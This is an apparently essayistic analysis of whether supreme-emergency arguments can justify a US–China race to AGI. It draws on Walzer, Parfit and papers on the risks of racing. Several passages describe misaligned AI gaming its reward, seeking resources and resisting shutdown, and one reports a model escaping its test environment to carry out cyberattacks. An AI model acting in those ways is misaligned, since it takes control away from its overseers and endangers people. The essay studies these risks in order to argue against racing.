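# Self-defeating emergency arguments for an AI race

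## The emergency case for an AI race

The emergency argument for an artificial intelligence (AI) race is that a rival state winning would be so dangerous that a nation is justified in setting aside safety constraints to win. Safety constraints are the rules and practices that stop developers from building or releasing powerful systems before they know how to make them safe. In most versions, the nation is the United States and the rival is China. Critics call the argument self-defeating, meaning that a nation that followed it would achieve its own aims less well.

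The argument combines a forecast about technology with an old question in the ethics of war, whether a community facing destruction may break rules it would otherwise keep.

### Powerful AI and how it could go wrong

Much of the writing on the AI race concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence, still only a theoretical possibility, would far exceed the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts cited in the paper, the estimates gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it has already arrived.

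The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. AI coding agents already do important work in AI engineering. If each generation of systems could design a successor that was better at designing the next, each advance would help produce another, a process known as an intelligence explosion. Sceptics point out that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. The possibility matters to the case for a race because a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability during an explosion.

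Such a gap might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, usually defined, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), as a technological lead large enough to permit "complete world domination". Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence could give one state a decisive military advantage only if two conditions held. First, military capability would have to jump very fast, since rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere with it. Second, the technology would have to undermine existing deterrents, above all the threat of nuclear retaliation, perhaps by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that it could do this, and argues that countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligent attacker.

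All of this assumes that the state that builds the system can direct it. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It can arise from training. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, developers reward behaviour as a proxy for what they want, and a capable system often finds an unintended way to get the reward. Even when a system behaves well throughout training, its developers may not know why, and it may behave quite differently once it is in use.

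Misalignment is a nuisance in a weak system, but in a superintelligent one it could lead to loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct, constrain or shut down powerful AI systems. The system would not have to be malicious or conscious. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown, so a system pursuing the wrong goal would have reason to acquire resources and prevent its own shutdown. How likely this is remains in dispute. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be very confident either that misaligned power-seeking poses a large risk to humanity's existence or that it poses none.

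### Supreme emergency

Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, developed the idea of supreme emergency in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He took the phrase from Winston Churchill, who had used it to describe Britain's predicament in 1939. Walzer defends a strict rule that armies may not deliberately kill civilians, even to win sooner. He allows a narrow exception for a supreme emergency, when a political community faces an imminent threat so grave that it may override otherwise binding rules.

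The threat has to be imminent and grave. It is imminent if disaster is so close that the community cannot safely wait to see whether it passes. By a grave threat, Walzer meant one like enslavement or massacre. He did not count ordinary defeat, because people whose state loses a war, territory or influence usually go on living much as before. His main case is Britain after the fall of France in 1940, when a Nazi victory looked near and bombers were almost the only means of striking at Germany. Walzer thought the decision to bomb German cities was defensible then. He thought it stopped being defensible once the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war and a German victory was no longer expected, although the bombing went on until 1945.

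Walzer's view differs from a simple weighing of costs and benefits because the rule still binds leaders while they override it. The civilians under the bombs kept their right not to be attacked, and the people who gave the orders wronged them and carry guilt for it. Walzer discusses Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, whom Britain slighted after the war while honouring other commanders. Walzer saw this slight as a way for a country to disown killing that it had once needed.

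An exception made for bombing may not carry over to technology policy, since nobody who skips a safety test is aiming to kill. Yet safety constraints on powerful AI would protect many people who have no say in the race, including citizens of countries outside it, and a government that dropped the constraints would expose those people to a danger they had not accepted. On that view, there is a binding rule against dropping the constraints, which an emergency might override.

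### The argument in steps

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing, but they begin by setting out the case for it. On their definition a state races when its main motive in developing advanced AI is to get to AGI faster than others. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow down its competitors. They find four assumptions behind the policy. These concern national self-interest, so an argument that a nation *may* drop its safety constraints needs something more, and Walzer's exception can supply it. Put together, the emergency argument runs:

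1. It is technically feasible to build AGI, or some other very powerful form of AI, soon.
2. Whoever controls such AI while competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
4. Some rival is racing to build such AI, or is likely to.
5. A political community may override rules that otherwise bind when it faces an imminent threat that is grave enough.
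6. Safety constraints cost time, and a nation that keeps them may lose to a rival that does not.
7. Therefore the nation may set aside its safety constraints in order to win first.

The threat is supposed to be imminent because AGI is near and a rival is building it quickly. If AGI lay far in the future, or if nobody else were building it quickly, there would be time for ordinary precautions. The threat is supposed to be grave because a hostile rival could gain a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AGI is supposed to produce this advantage. It would automate most or all labour, large groups of AGI systems would speed up economic and technological progress, and superiority in those fields would turn into military superiority. Without the prospect of such an advantage, the argument loses most of its force, because a country that fell behind could catch up in time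 and the others could jointly resist the leader. There would also hardly be a race, since a race needs a finishing line and something like the growth of national income has none.

The conclusion is that an all-out race is justified, meaning a policy that puts being the first to build the most powerful AI above everything else, including safety work that takes time. Many people who want their country to lead in AI do not want such a race.

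### Who makes the argument

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a prominent official call for a race. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security, and all 12 members voted for the report. The Commission urged Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task (a definition closer to what others call superintelligence). It suggested giving multiyear contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and giving the supplies the project would need a "DX Rating", a priority status in defence procurement.

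This is wartime language, and the comparison with the atomic bomb implies an emergency. But the recommendation does not mention the country's safety rules, let alone claim that the country may suspend them. *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper from the same body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a contest that will shape "the global balance of power for decades". A shift in the balance of power would be serious, but it is the kind of loss that Walzer thought insufficient for an emergency. A reader has to supply the moral premises to find the emergency argument in the Commission's work.

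Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, came much closer to stating it. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake", a line that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote as the essence of the racing view. He expected those who have superintelligence to completely dominate those who lack it. The threat he describes is both near and total, so he is describing an emergency in Walzer's sense, though he doesn't name Walzer. His conclusion is milder than the one above, since he would use part of an American lead to work on safety.

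The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published an essay that ranked the dangers more explicitly: "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, also made part of the case in 2024, when he called on a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He has since asked for a slowdown. In September 2026, he argued that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, according to Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*.

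President Donald Trump rejected the idea within a day. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland on 13 September, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), adding that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that losing the lead would be "a national security threat", though he also wanted some guardrails. Trump's slogan implies that the stakes could hardly be higher, and the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. However, he does not plead an emergency, and he does not need one to justify ignoring a danger he considers imaginary. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes him dismissing AI companies' fears as "a hoax" and saying that robots will not take over the world.

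His remarks in July came closer to weighing one danger against another. After an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and carried out cyberattacks, he said that his administration was "looking at controls" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*), but he did not want restrictions that would put the country second to China. Even there he was describing a trade-off and did not claim a right to override a rule he accepted.

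The full argument is a reconstruction, because Aschenbrenner argues that there is an emergency but does not advocate an all-out race, while Trump wants the race but denies the danger that would make it a hard choice. The reconstruction is worth examining because it is the best defence available to anyone who admits that safety constraints guard against a real catastrophe but still wants to drop them.

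Critics of the emergency case can concede much of it. Katzke and Futerman present their case against racing as an internal critique that starts from the other side's assumptions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise accept all four assumptions for much of their paper. Rendall and colleagues, however, think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The threat would meet Walzer's test of gravity if an authoritarian state with a decisive advantage could abolish free elections far beyond its borders and make its rule permanent, and if even a rival with no such plans would be a grave threat merely because it could carry them out.

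The objection is that an emergency justifies only measures that reduce the overall threat to what the nation is trying to protect, including any new dangers they create. A race without safety constraints raises the odds of losing control of an AI strong enough to overpower every state, including the one that built it. If that adds at least as much danger as winning would remove, the race is unjustified by the emergency argument's own standard.

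## What an emergency can justify: necessity and prospect of success

The idea that an emergency justifies only measures that reduce the threat comes from the ethics of self-defence and war. Philosophers in that field set conditions for doing harm to prevent harm, and three bear on an AI race. The success condition requires that the measure have a reasonable prospect of averting or reducing the threat. The necessity condition requires that no less harmful measure would meet the threat about as well. The proportionality condition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) defines it, requires that the bad effects of a defensive act not be excessive in relation to the good it achieves.

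People often confuse necessity with proportionality, and the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke separates them with an example. Children are suffering from heat exhaustion in a locked car, and a passer-by has a screwdriver and somebody else's valuable antique war club. If the screwdriver probably won't break the toughened glass in time, using the club is necessary. If there is also a brick within reach, using the club is unnecessary, though damaging it to save the children's lives would still be proportionate. Breaking the window to save wilting flowers would be disproportionate, even if there were no other way to save them. Using a rolled-up newspaper would fail the success condition, because it couldn't break the glass.

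In 1884 an English court had to separate the conditions in the case of Dudley and Stephens, two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten the cabin boy. The jury accepted that they would otherwise have died before rescue came, but the court did not accept that the killing was the lesser evil. Uniacke also points out that "necessary" is an incomplete word, because a thing has to be necessary *for* something. Someone who says that a nation must race to AGI still has to say what the race would prevent, and then it is fair to ask whether racing would prevent that.

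Necessity is harder to judge when the options differ in how likely they are to work. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, imagines a defender who can disarm his attacker, breaking her rib, with a 50% chance of saving his own life, or shoot her dead with a 90% chance. If he must always choose the least harmful option that could work, he has to disarm her, even if that has only a 10% chance of saving him. Lazar instead compares the options in pairs. A harsher option is necessary only if the extra harm it averts justifies the extra harm it risks, with harm to bystanders counting for more than harm to the attacker. If a mild response inflicts 10 units of harm and averts 10, while a harsh one inflicts 15 and averts 14, the harsh response is unnecessary because it adds five units of harm to prevent four.

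Uniacke mostly excludes this kind of moral weighing from the necessity condition, which she treats as mainly a prediction about what will work. The disagreement makes little difference to the case for a race, because harm that achieves nothing is unnecessary on either account. A measure with no prospect of success therefore also fails the necessity condition.

### The bombing of German cities

In June 1940, British orders still forbade indiscriminate bombing. After the German raid on Coventry that November, Bomber Command had orders simply to aim at the centre of a city, and by early 1942 the aiming points were built-up areas rather than dockyards or aircraft factories. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, thought bombing could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) judges that the campaign was defensible at first but not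 later, and his judgment depends heavily on whether the bombing was necessary and likely to succeed.

Poor navigation explains part of the policy. A 1941 study found that only about two-thirds of the planes sent out attacked their target, and only a third of those, or about two in nine of all the planes, dropped their bombs within five miles of it. A fairly large city was the smallest target crews could reasonably aim at.

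Walzer imagines himself in power and says he would order the raids if, without them, Germany's eventual defeat would be radically less probable. He calls this wagering a "determinate crime" against an "immeasurable evil", and he would not make the wager if there were even a reasonable chance of avoiding the evil another way. By July 1942 Churchill himself was writing that Russian successes and American help had opened other possibilities, and from then on the bombing failed the necessity condition. By Walzer's count, the campaign killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and far more of those civilians died after the emergency than during it.

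As the war went on, the defence of the bombing changed, and Arthur Harris and others argued that it would end the war sooner and save lives overall. Walzer thinks this would not justify the bombing even if it were true, because winning sooner or with fewer deaths is not the same as escaping a disaster.

Walzer's argument depends heavily on how well the bombing worked. He admits that he has no clear notion of what the probabilities were, so his defence of the early raids is conditional. If the raids did nothing to stop Hitler, Britain killed civilians for no purpose and the emergency plea failed from the beginning. There were reasons at the time to doubt that the bombing would work. Crews who missed by five miles were unlikely to stop a factory, so the campaign had to work largely by breaking morale. A group of scientists sharply attacked Cherwell's calculations, and there was military pressure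 to postpone the offensive and use the bombers to support ground forces.

According to Walzer, many experts believed by 1977 that the war might have ended sooner if the Allies had concentrated more of their air power on targets such as oil refineries. If so, the later raids on cities may have prolonged the war by diverting aircraft from those targets. But this doesn't show what a reasonable person should have expected in late 1940, when Britain had almost no other way to attack Germany.

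Some philosophers reject the exception entirely. C. A. J. Coady objects that if states may plead supreme emergency, it is hard to explain why other groups facing destruction may not, including groups that turn to terrorism. Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, considers whether a nation's enemies could use the same plea. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer partly by arguing that his exemption is very narrow. That defence depends on applying the conditions strictly. If the plea required only sufficient fear, it would excuse almost anything, and if Washington could use it to justify an AI race, so could Beijing.

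### Counting the danger that a measure creates

In Walzer's account, the danger of the bombing falls on German civilians. Some measures also endanger the people they are meant to protect, and in those cases it is not enough to ask what happens to the original threat. The relevant quantity is net threat reduction, the fall in the total probability-weighted harm to whatever people are trying to protect, counting any dangers that the measure itself creates. Suppose each possible disaster *i* would do harm *hᵢ* and has probability *pᵢ* without the measure and *pᵢ′* with it. Then:

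net threat reduction = Σ *pᵢhᵢ* − Σ *pᵢ′hᵢ*

If the result is negative, the measure has made things worse.

Take a wildfire with a 30% chance of reaching a town and destroying it. The fire chief can order a backburn, a fire that crews light on purpose to use up the fuel in the wildfire's path. This would cut the wildfire's chance of reaching the town to 10%. However, the backburn has an independent 25% chance of getting out of control and destroying the town itself. The town survives only if it escapes both fires, and the probability of that is 0.9 × 0.75, or 67.5%. The risk of losing the town has therefore gone *up*, from 30% to 32.5%. (Adding 10% and 25% gives 35%, but this counts twice the 2.5% chance that both fires would reach the town.)

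The backburn would reduce the danger from the wildfire by two-thirds, but people in the town want their houses to survive both fires. The chief's appeal to the emergency therefore fails this test. It would pass only if the backburn's chance of destroying the town were below about 22%.

Exchanging one danger for another can still be sensible. If an escaped backburn would destroy only half the town, the expected loss would be 10% plus half of 22.5%, or about 21% of the town, compared with 30% if the chief did nothing. The backburn would still fail the necessity condition if crews could instead bulldoze a firebreak that cut the risk to 15% and endangered nobody. It might also be disproportionate if it were certain to destroy a village over the hill that the wildfire would never have reached. The villagers would have a strong complaint even though the backburn made the town safer.

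Lazar's accounting suggests that damage to the town bears on whether the backburn succeeds. He compares the harm a defender inflicts with the harm he averts, and he counts any incidental harm to the defender himself when calculating the harm averted. This also seems right to me as a matter of ordinary usage, though someone who favors the backburn might say that success just means stopping the wildfire, and that damage to the town should be considered separately, under proportionality.

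If a bodyguard's client dies in the crossfire, the problem is that the bodyguard failed to protect the client, not that the protection did too much harm.

The distinction matters when the stakes are very high. Greater stakes can make more harm to outsiders proportionate, but they don't help justify a measure that increases the risk to what is at stake. If the town were a city of ten million people, the backburn would still raise the risk of losing it from 30% to 32.5%, and the expected loss would be far larger.

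A positive result is necessary but not sufficient to justify an emergency measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that innocent people keep their right not to be harmed even when harming them is the lesser evil, so the good achieved has to be substantially greater than the harm done. Walzer likewise supposed that bombing German cities would make a radical difference to Britain's chances. Lowering the risk from 30% to 29% would be a positive result, but it would hardly justify a backburn that endangered someone else's home.

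Sometimes a government has helped to create the need it cites as a justification. Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, defended the atomic bombing of Japan as a way of avoiding a much greater slaughter. Walzer replies that the United States was threatening that slaughter, because it insisted on unconditional surrender and had not tried to negotiate. The Encyclopedia discusses the smaller case of a man under attack who destroys his own Taser and then has only a gun to defend himself. Philosophers disagree about whether he may shoot, but he probably fails the necessity condition. A government that had refused to talk to its rival would face a similar difficulty if it said that racing was the only option left.

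### Hopeless and desperate cases

The success condition has a disturbing implication. In April 1943, Jews in the Warsaw ghetto took up arms against the Germans who were deporting them to Treblinka, knowing that they would almost certainly die. If defensive killing must have a reasonable prospect of success, they seem to have had no right to fight.

The philosopher Daniel Statman found this conclusion shocking. He answers that the fighters were defending their honour rather than their lives, in a passage that *Honorable Survivors* (Hereth 2022) quotes at length. By resisting, they refused to be passive objects, and such resistance succeeds even if everyone who takes part dies. Hereth objects that Statman faces a dilemma. If people can keep their honour without violence, then violence is not necessary to protect it. If they cannot, then victims who did not fight back lost their honour, which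 is a repugnant thing to say. Other philosophers justify hopeless resistance as a protest, or as giving aggressors what they deserve.

Whichever answer is best, it gives little help to a government considering a dangerous policy. The ghetto fighters fought the people who were murdering them, while a government that drops safety constraints endangers bystanders and its own citizens. The government also claims that the policy will prevent foreign domination, and it can't appeal to honour instead if the policy makes disaster more likely.

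Governments may face a stricter standard than individuals. Uniacke argues in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success* (2014) that war requires a reasonable prospect of success while personal self-defence does not, and she traces the difference to the nature of political authority. Lang (2024), in *Against the Odds*, gives a reason for the stricter rule, even though it can seem to favour bullies by giving victims less right to resist stronger aggressors. Leaders order other people to fight, and civilians die as well, so leaders are not free to take the risks that a person may take with his own life.

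Lang takes a "reasonable" prospect of success to mean one that is not very low, without fixing a number. A small chance of success, unlike no chance at all, may be worth taking if the alternative is near-certain ruin. Suppose that the wildfire had a 90% chance of reaching the town, and that the backburn would cut this only to 60% and still had a 25% chance of getting out of control. The total risk would fall from 90% to 70%, so the chief would have a good case for a measure that was foolish when the original danger was 30%.

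Desperation can therefore justify a dangerous measure, so it matters a good deal whether the situation really is desperate. Anyone who wants to take the measure has a motive to exaggerate the original threat. Walzer recommends a "wary disbelief of wartime rhetoric" for much the same reason.

### Evidence, luck and the burden of proof

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, experts forecast that Kyiv would fall within the week. Lawfare's *Revising, or Rejecting, ‘Reasonable Prospect of Success’ in Just Wars?* points out that Ukraine did not then seem to have a reasonable chance of winning, so its resistance would have failed the traditional test. Kyiv did not fall. One could say that the forecasts were poor evidence, that the test is too strict, or that the actual outcome is what counts.

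Lazar judges necessity by the evidence available to the defender at the time. He imagines a man who shoots an attacker dead without knowing that a hidden button under his desk would have raised a barrier between them. On the evidence available to him, the shooting was necessary. Another defender could use a rifle but instead throws a grenade at an attacker standing next to a bystander. By a fluke nobody dies, but the defender still took an unnecessary risk. Lazar prefers this standard mainly because a defender with perfect knowledge could nearly always find a gentler way to stop an attack, so lethal defence would almost never be permissible if necessity were judged by the full facts.

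Policy also needs a standard that leaders can apply before they act. By this standard, a nation that won an AI race after dropping its safety constraints would not have shown that it was right to drop them, because it might just have been lucky. Walzer likewise says that even if he won his wager, the crime might have been unnecessary.

Evidence can also change after a policy begins. Many of the scientists who urged President Roosevelt to build an atomic bomb were refugees from Europe who feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 they learned that German scientists had made little progress. Their emergency was over, Walzer writes, but the programme went on, and they could not decide how the bomb would be used. Einstein said that he would "never have lifted a finger" if he had known that the Germans would fail.

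When the probabilities are disputed, the burden of proof falls first on the person who pleads an emergency, because the ordinary rule stands unless someone makes a case for overriding it. Walzer expects that person to have studied the case closely, taken the best advice available and looked for alternatives. Discussing the 2003 invasion of Iraq in a later preface to his book, he adds another constraint. The case for war depended on an optimistic view of its toll, and he thought leaders had no moral right to such optimism when other people would bear the risk.

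A supporter of racing could reply that caution also imposes a risk on people who did not choose it, by leaving their nation exposed to a hostile rival, so the burden of proof should not fall on only one side. Lazar gives this reply some support. He argues that doubt about whether a threat is real or unjustified makes harmful defence harder to justify, but also that hardly any killing in war would be permissible if soldiers had to meet the standard of individual self-defence. So the burden of proof can't require certainty, or nobody could ever act in an emergency.

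It can still require evidence on the points that decide the matter. Suppose that experts put the backburn's chance of destroying the town between 10% and 40%. The total risk to the town would be between 19% and 46% with the backburn, compared with 30% without it. The chief does not have to know the exact figure, but he needs good grounds for thinking that the backburn's own chance of destroying the town is below 22%, and the fact that a wildfire is approaching doesn't provide them.

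## How an emergency argument can defeat itself

A fire chief who lights a backburn to save a town fails by his own standard if the backburn makes losing the town more likely. A critic can therefore call a policy self-defeating without agreeing with its supporters about values. But people use "self-defeating" for several different faults, some of which do little to weaken an argument. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguishes these faults and concludes that all the best-known theories of morality and rationality are self-defeating in some way, and that in some cases this shows nothing.

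### Parfit's distinctions

Parfit starts from the aims that a theory gives to the people who accept it. He uses the letter T for any theory and calls these its "T-given aims". His main example is the self-interest theory, on which each person's aim is that his own life go as well as possible. A theory can defeat itself directly or indirectly, and individually or collectively, which makes four combinations:

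- **Directly individually:** someone who successfully follows the theory is certain to achieve his own T-given aims worse than if he had not.
- **Directly collectively:** if everyone in a group successfully follows the theory, it is certain that the T-given aims of each will be worse achieved than if nobody had.
- **Indirectly individually:** someone who tries to achieve his T-given aims achieves them worse, on the whole.
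- **Indirectly collectively:** the bad effects come from a whole group's having the motives that go with the theory.

Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a review of the book, reports Parfit's example of the last kind. If everyone were a "pure do-gooder", disposed to do whatever would have the best results, the world would probably go worse than if people had some other dispositions, such as a refusal to kill even when killing seemed likely to do good.

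Parfit illustrates indirect self-defeat with a man whose car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and promises her a large reward, payable at his house, if she takes him home. But he never does anything he believes will be worse for him, so he wouldn't pay once he was home. He is also a hopeless liar, so she can tell. She drives off and he spends the night in the desert. His disposition harms him, even though he has made no mistake in pursuing his interests.

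Parfit denies that this refutes the self-interest theory. On that theory, the man should get rid of his disposition if he can, since he would be better off without it. If a patient refuses a doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate and dies, the death is no objection to the advice. Parfit also mentions a cruder case, a thief who steals whenever he thinks he can get away with it and often goes to prison. The thief achieves his aims badly because he misjudges what will serve them, which is a fault in him and not in the theory.

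Adams thinks Parfit is too easy on the self-interest theory. Perhaps some moral code would guide people to their own good more reliably than their own judgment does, but they could not bring themselves to believe this when the two disagreed. Adams would count that as a potentially serious criticism of the theory.

### The principle and the policy

The emergency argument uses Walzer's exception, limited to measures that reduce the threat, to justify an all-out race. If racing would increase the total danger to the community, a nation that raced would be like Parfit's thief, pursuing a permitted aim by a means that frustrates it. The principle behind the exception would still hold, and a government that declined to race because of the risks would be applying it correctly.

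A critic of racing can therefore accept everything Walzer says about supreme emergency. Philosophers such as Coady, who reject the exception altogether, object to the argument for a different reason.

Parfit's definitions of direct self-defeat require certainty, and nobody is certain how an AI race would end. For risky choices he uses expected benefits instead, and a critic of racing can do the same. By that standard, a race defeats its own purpose if it does not reduce the expected threat overall.

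The principle could still be indirectly self-defeating. Governments that believe in emergency exceptions might see emergencies too readily, and a flat ban on dropping safety constraints might then protect their citizens better than case-by-case judgment would. Adams had this sort of more reliable code in mind. That would be a reason to keep the exception out of government policy even if it is sound in theory. Critics of the race don't need to show this much.

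### The net-risk version

The simplest form of the objection compares the danger that racing removes with the danger that it adds:

1. An emergency licenses dropping safety constraints only if doing so reduces the total danger to the community.
2. Dropping them in order to race would reduce the danger of rival domination by some amount.
3. It would increase other dangers, above all loss of control, by at least as much.
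4. Therefore the emergency does not license dropping them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum support the third premise by describing five routes to a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Misaligned AGI could take power from humans. A group in control of perfectly obedient AGI could use it to dominate everyone else. A nation could start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI. Rapid advances could disrupt one part of society after another until the whole collapsed. People could gradually hand power to AI systems, because their competitors were doing so, until humans no longer had control.

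These routes depend on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. Solving the alignment problem would by itself block only the first. Blocking the rest requires agreements between states, new laws and institutional changes, all of which take time and public discussion. A race would leave less time for this work and encourage secrecy.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think people expect too much from winning. A rival that can steal the leading model need not fall far behind, and in 2025 AI companies were far from able to stop a determined state from stealing one. Observers generally rated the companies' security at level two or three on a scale where level five means defending against the highest-priority operations of the best-equipped states. If theft kept the rival close, the nation would have given up safety without gaining a lead.

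If its premises are true, the net-risk version shows that a particular nation is wrong to race in its particular situation. That is a strong conclusion, but it depends on estimates that could favour racing instead. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose a race, give an example with invented figures that favour racing. The United States believes that if it develops superintelligence, there is a 10% chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence and that the result will be either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which it regards as equally bad. A state that cares only about its own survival will go ahead. The example compares building superintelligence with not building it, while the emergency argument concerns building it without safety constraints, but the net-risk version does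 not rule out figures like these.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, restate the case against racing as three risks: being overtaken by the rival, starting a war and losing control of AI. The first two are familiar from older arms races. At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. They doubt that China is racing yet, but think that American talk of a race could provoke it to start. This possibility casts doubt on the second premise of the net-risk version, the concession that racing reduces the danger of rival domination. If an American race turned a cautious China into a reckless competitor, that danger might rise too, leaving nothing to offset the added risk of losing control.

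Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of military decisions, possibly including decisions about nuclear weapons. They also expect it to make the balance of power harder to judge. A government can't count a rival's AI capability the way it can count missiles, so each side might go to war believing that it would probably win. The new risk is loss of control. A state with a decisive advantage could put itself at the top of an international hierarchy, but they warn that a superintelligence outside human control could take that place instead. They give reasons to expect the total danger to rise, but they do not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

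### The shared-assumption version

Katzke and Futerman try to get further without estimates. They begin with the belief that makes people want to race, that superintelligence would be decisive in war, and draw unwelcome conclusions from it:

1. The case for a race assumes that superintelligence could overpower the armed forces of a great power.
2. A system that could do this could also overpower the state that built it, if that state lost control of it.
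3. Superintelligence would probably give such an advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast.
4. Fast growth makes loss of control likelier, because control methods that work on one system may fail on a much stronger one, and developers would have little time to find new methods.
5. Racing makes it likelier still, because competitors shift resources from control to capability.
6. Therefore anyone who accepts the reason for racing should also accept that a race would be extremely dangerous.

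The third premise is one of Katzke and Futerman's two conditions for a decisive advantage. A possible exception is that one country gradually extends its lead until it is decisive. They think this is less likely, because the losing states would have time to catch up or intervene.

The same belief about decisive power leads to two further dangers. A rival that expects to lose its independence has good reason to attack the project. Secrecy does not easily solve this, because a rival whose spies fail may turn to force, while one whose spies succeed will keep pace. Even if a state avoided war and kept control of its superintelligence, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over the state's own legislature, courts and army, as well as over China.

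A shorter version of the argument, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), presents war, loss of control and the concentration of power as successive barriers, and concludes that they make winning "nearly impossible". This goes too far. A state with an 80% chance of getting past each barrier would get past all three about half the time. (Of course, a government that offered its citizens a 50% chance of keeping their country would not normally claim to be protecting them.)

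The shared-assumption version shows that a supporter of racing can't consistently describe Chinese superintelligence as an irresistible weapon and American superintelligence as ordinary software with a few faults to fix. If the technology is powerful enough to justify the race, its failure would be correspondingly serious.

The argument does not establish that the danger is too great to accept. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and argue only that it is much likelier if superintelligence would be decisive than if it would not. Yet they conclude in the same discussion that the probability is high. Their premises do not support that conclusion, since a risk of one in a thousand could grow tenfold and still be only 1%. Someone who wants to conclude that a nation must not race still has to estimate the risks, and so has to rely on the net-risk version. Katzke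 and Futerman do show that rejecting the third premise of that version requires an argument.

### The collective version

A policy can also be sensible for each state and bad for all of them together:

1. Each state aims at its own safety.
2. Whatever its rival does, a state is safer if it races.
3. If every state races, each is less safe than if none had.
4. Therefore, if every state makes its best move, each achieves its own aim worse.

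This is direct collective self-defeat, and its standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. The police question two prisoners separately about a joint crime. If both confess, each gets 10 years, and if both stay silent, each gets two. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets 12. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve 10 years when they could have served two by staying silent.

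Parfit notes that people often described the US-Soviet arms race in this way, but he was not convinced. The description might fit secret research, but it fitted production and deployment less well because each side could see what the other was doing. The two governments also faced similar decisions repeatedly, so restraint by one might lead to restraint by the other. Parfit was also unsure that progress in research would let either side dictate terms. This doubt has less force if superintelligence would be decisive, but the others apply to AI as well.

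If all the premises of the collective version are true, though, all the states have reason to want an agreement that holds every one of them back. It does not follow that any state is making a mistake by racing, since the second premise is that racing makes that state safer. Adams compares the self-interest theory to a coach in a competitive sport, who never promised that his advice would work equally well if the other team took it too. A national security adviser could say the same to a president.

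Parfit believes that a morality, unlike a theory of individual rationality, is a code for everyone to follow, so a moral theory fails in its own terms if everyone does worse when everyone follows it. The emergency argument claims a moral permission, which would be available to Beijing as well as Washington. If Parfit is right, collective self-defeat might then count against the principle as well as the policy.

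Adams argues that even this would not be a failure in morality's own terms. In any case, the emergency principle may already contain the remedy. In Parfit's example, poor fishermen each overfish to feed their own children, and all the children end up worse fed. According to Adams, Parfit later accepted another philosopher's point that common-sense morality already requires the fishermen to try to agree on a limit. The necessity condition similarly requires states to try to reach an agreement, since a workable one would be a less harmful way to meet the threat.

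A critic can't apply both the collective and the net-risk versions to the same choice, because the collective version assumes that racing makes the state safer and the net-risk version assumes that it makes the state less safe. Katzke and Futerman reject the second premise of the collective version because they think a state would rather hold back if it could trust its rival to do the same. The collective version is more useful as a fallback, since it still supports changing the situation if racing turns out to be each state's safest move.

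### Could a decisive system be a mere tool?

A supporter of racing might answer the shared-assumption version by denying that a decisive system has to act on its own. Nuclear weapons never try to escape, and they need human operators, as AI Frontiers points out when contrasting them with superintelligence. An AI system that located enemy submarines or designed a missile defence might only answer questions, and its owners could use the answers to win a war.

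Katzke and Futerman reply that developers would probably build a decisive system as an agent with goals, because much of its military value comes from acting autonomously. This is a forecast and does not follow from the meaning of "decisive", so a decisive system could still be a tool.

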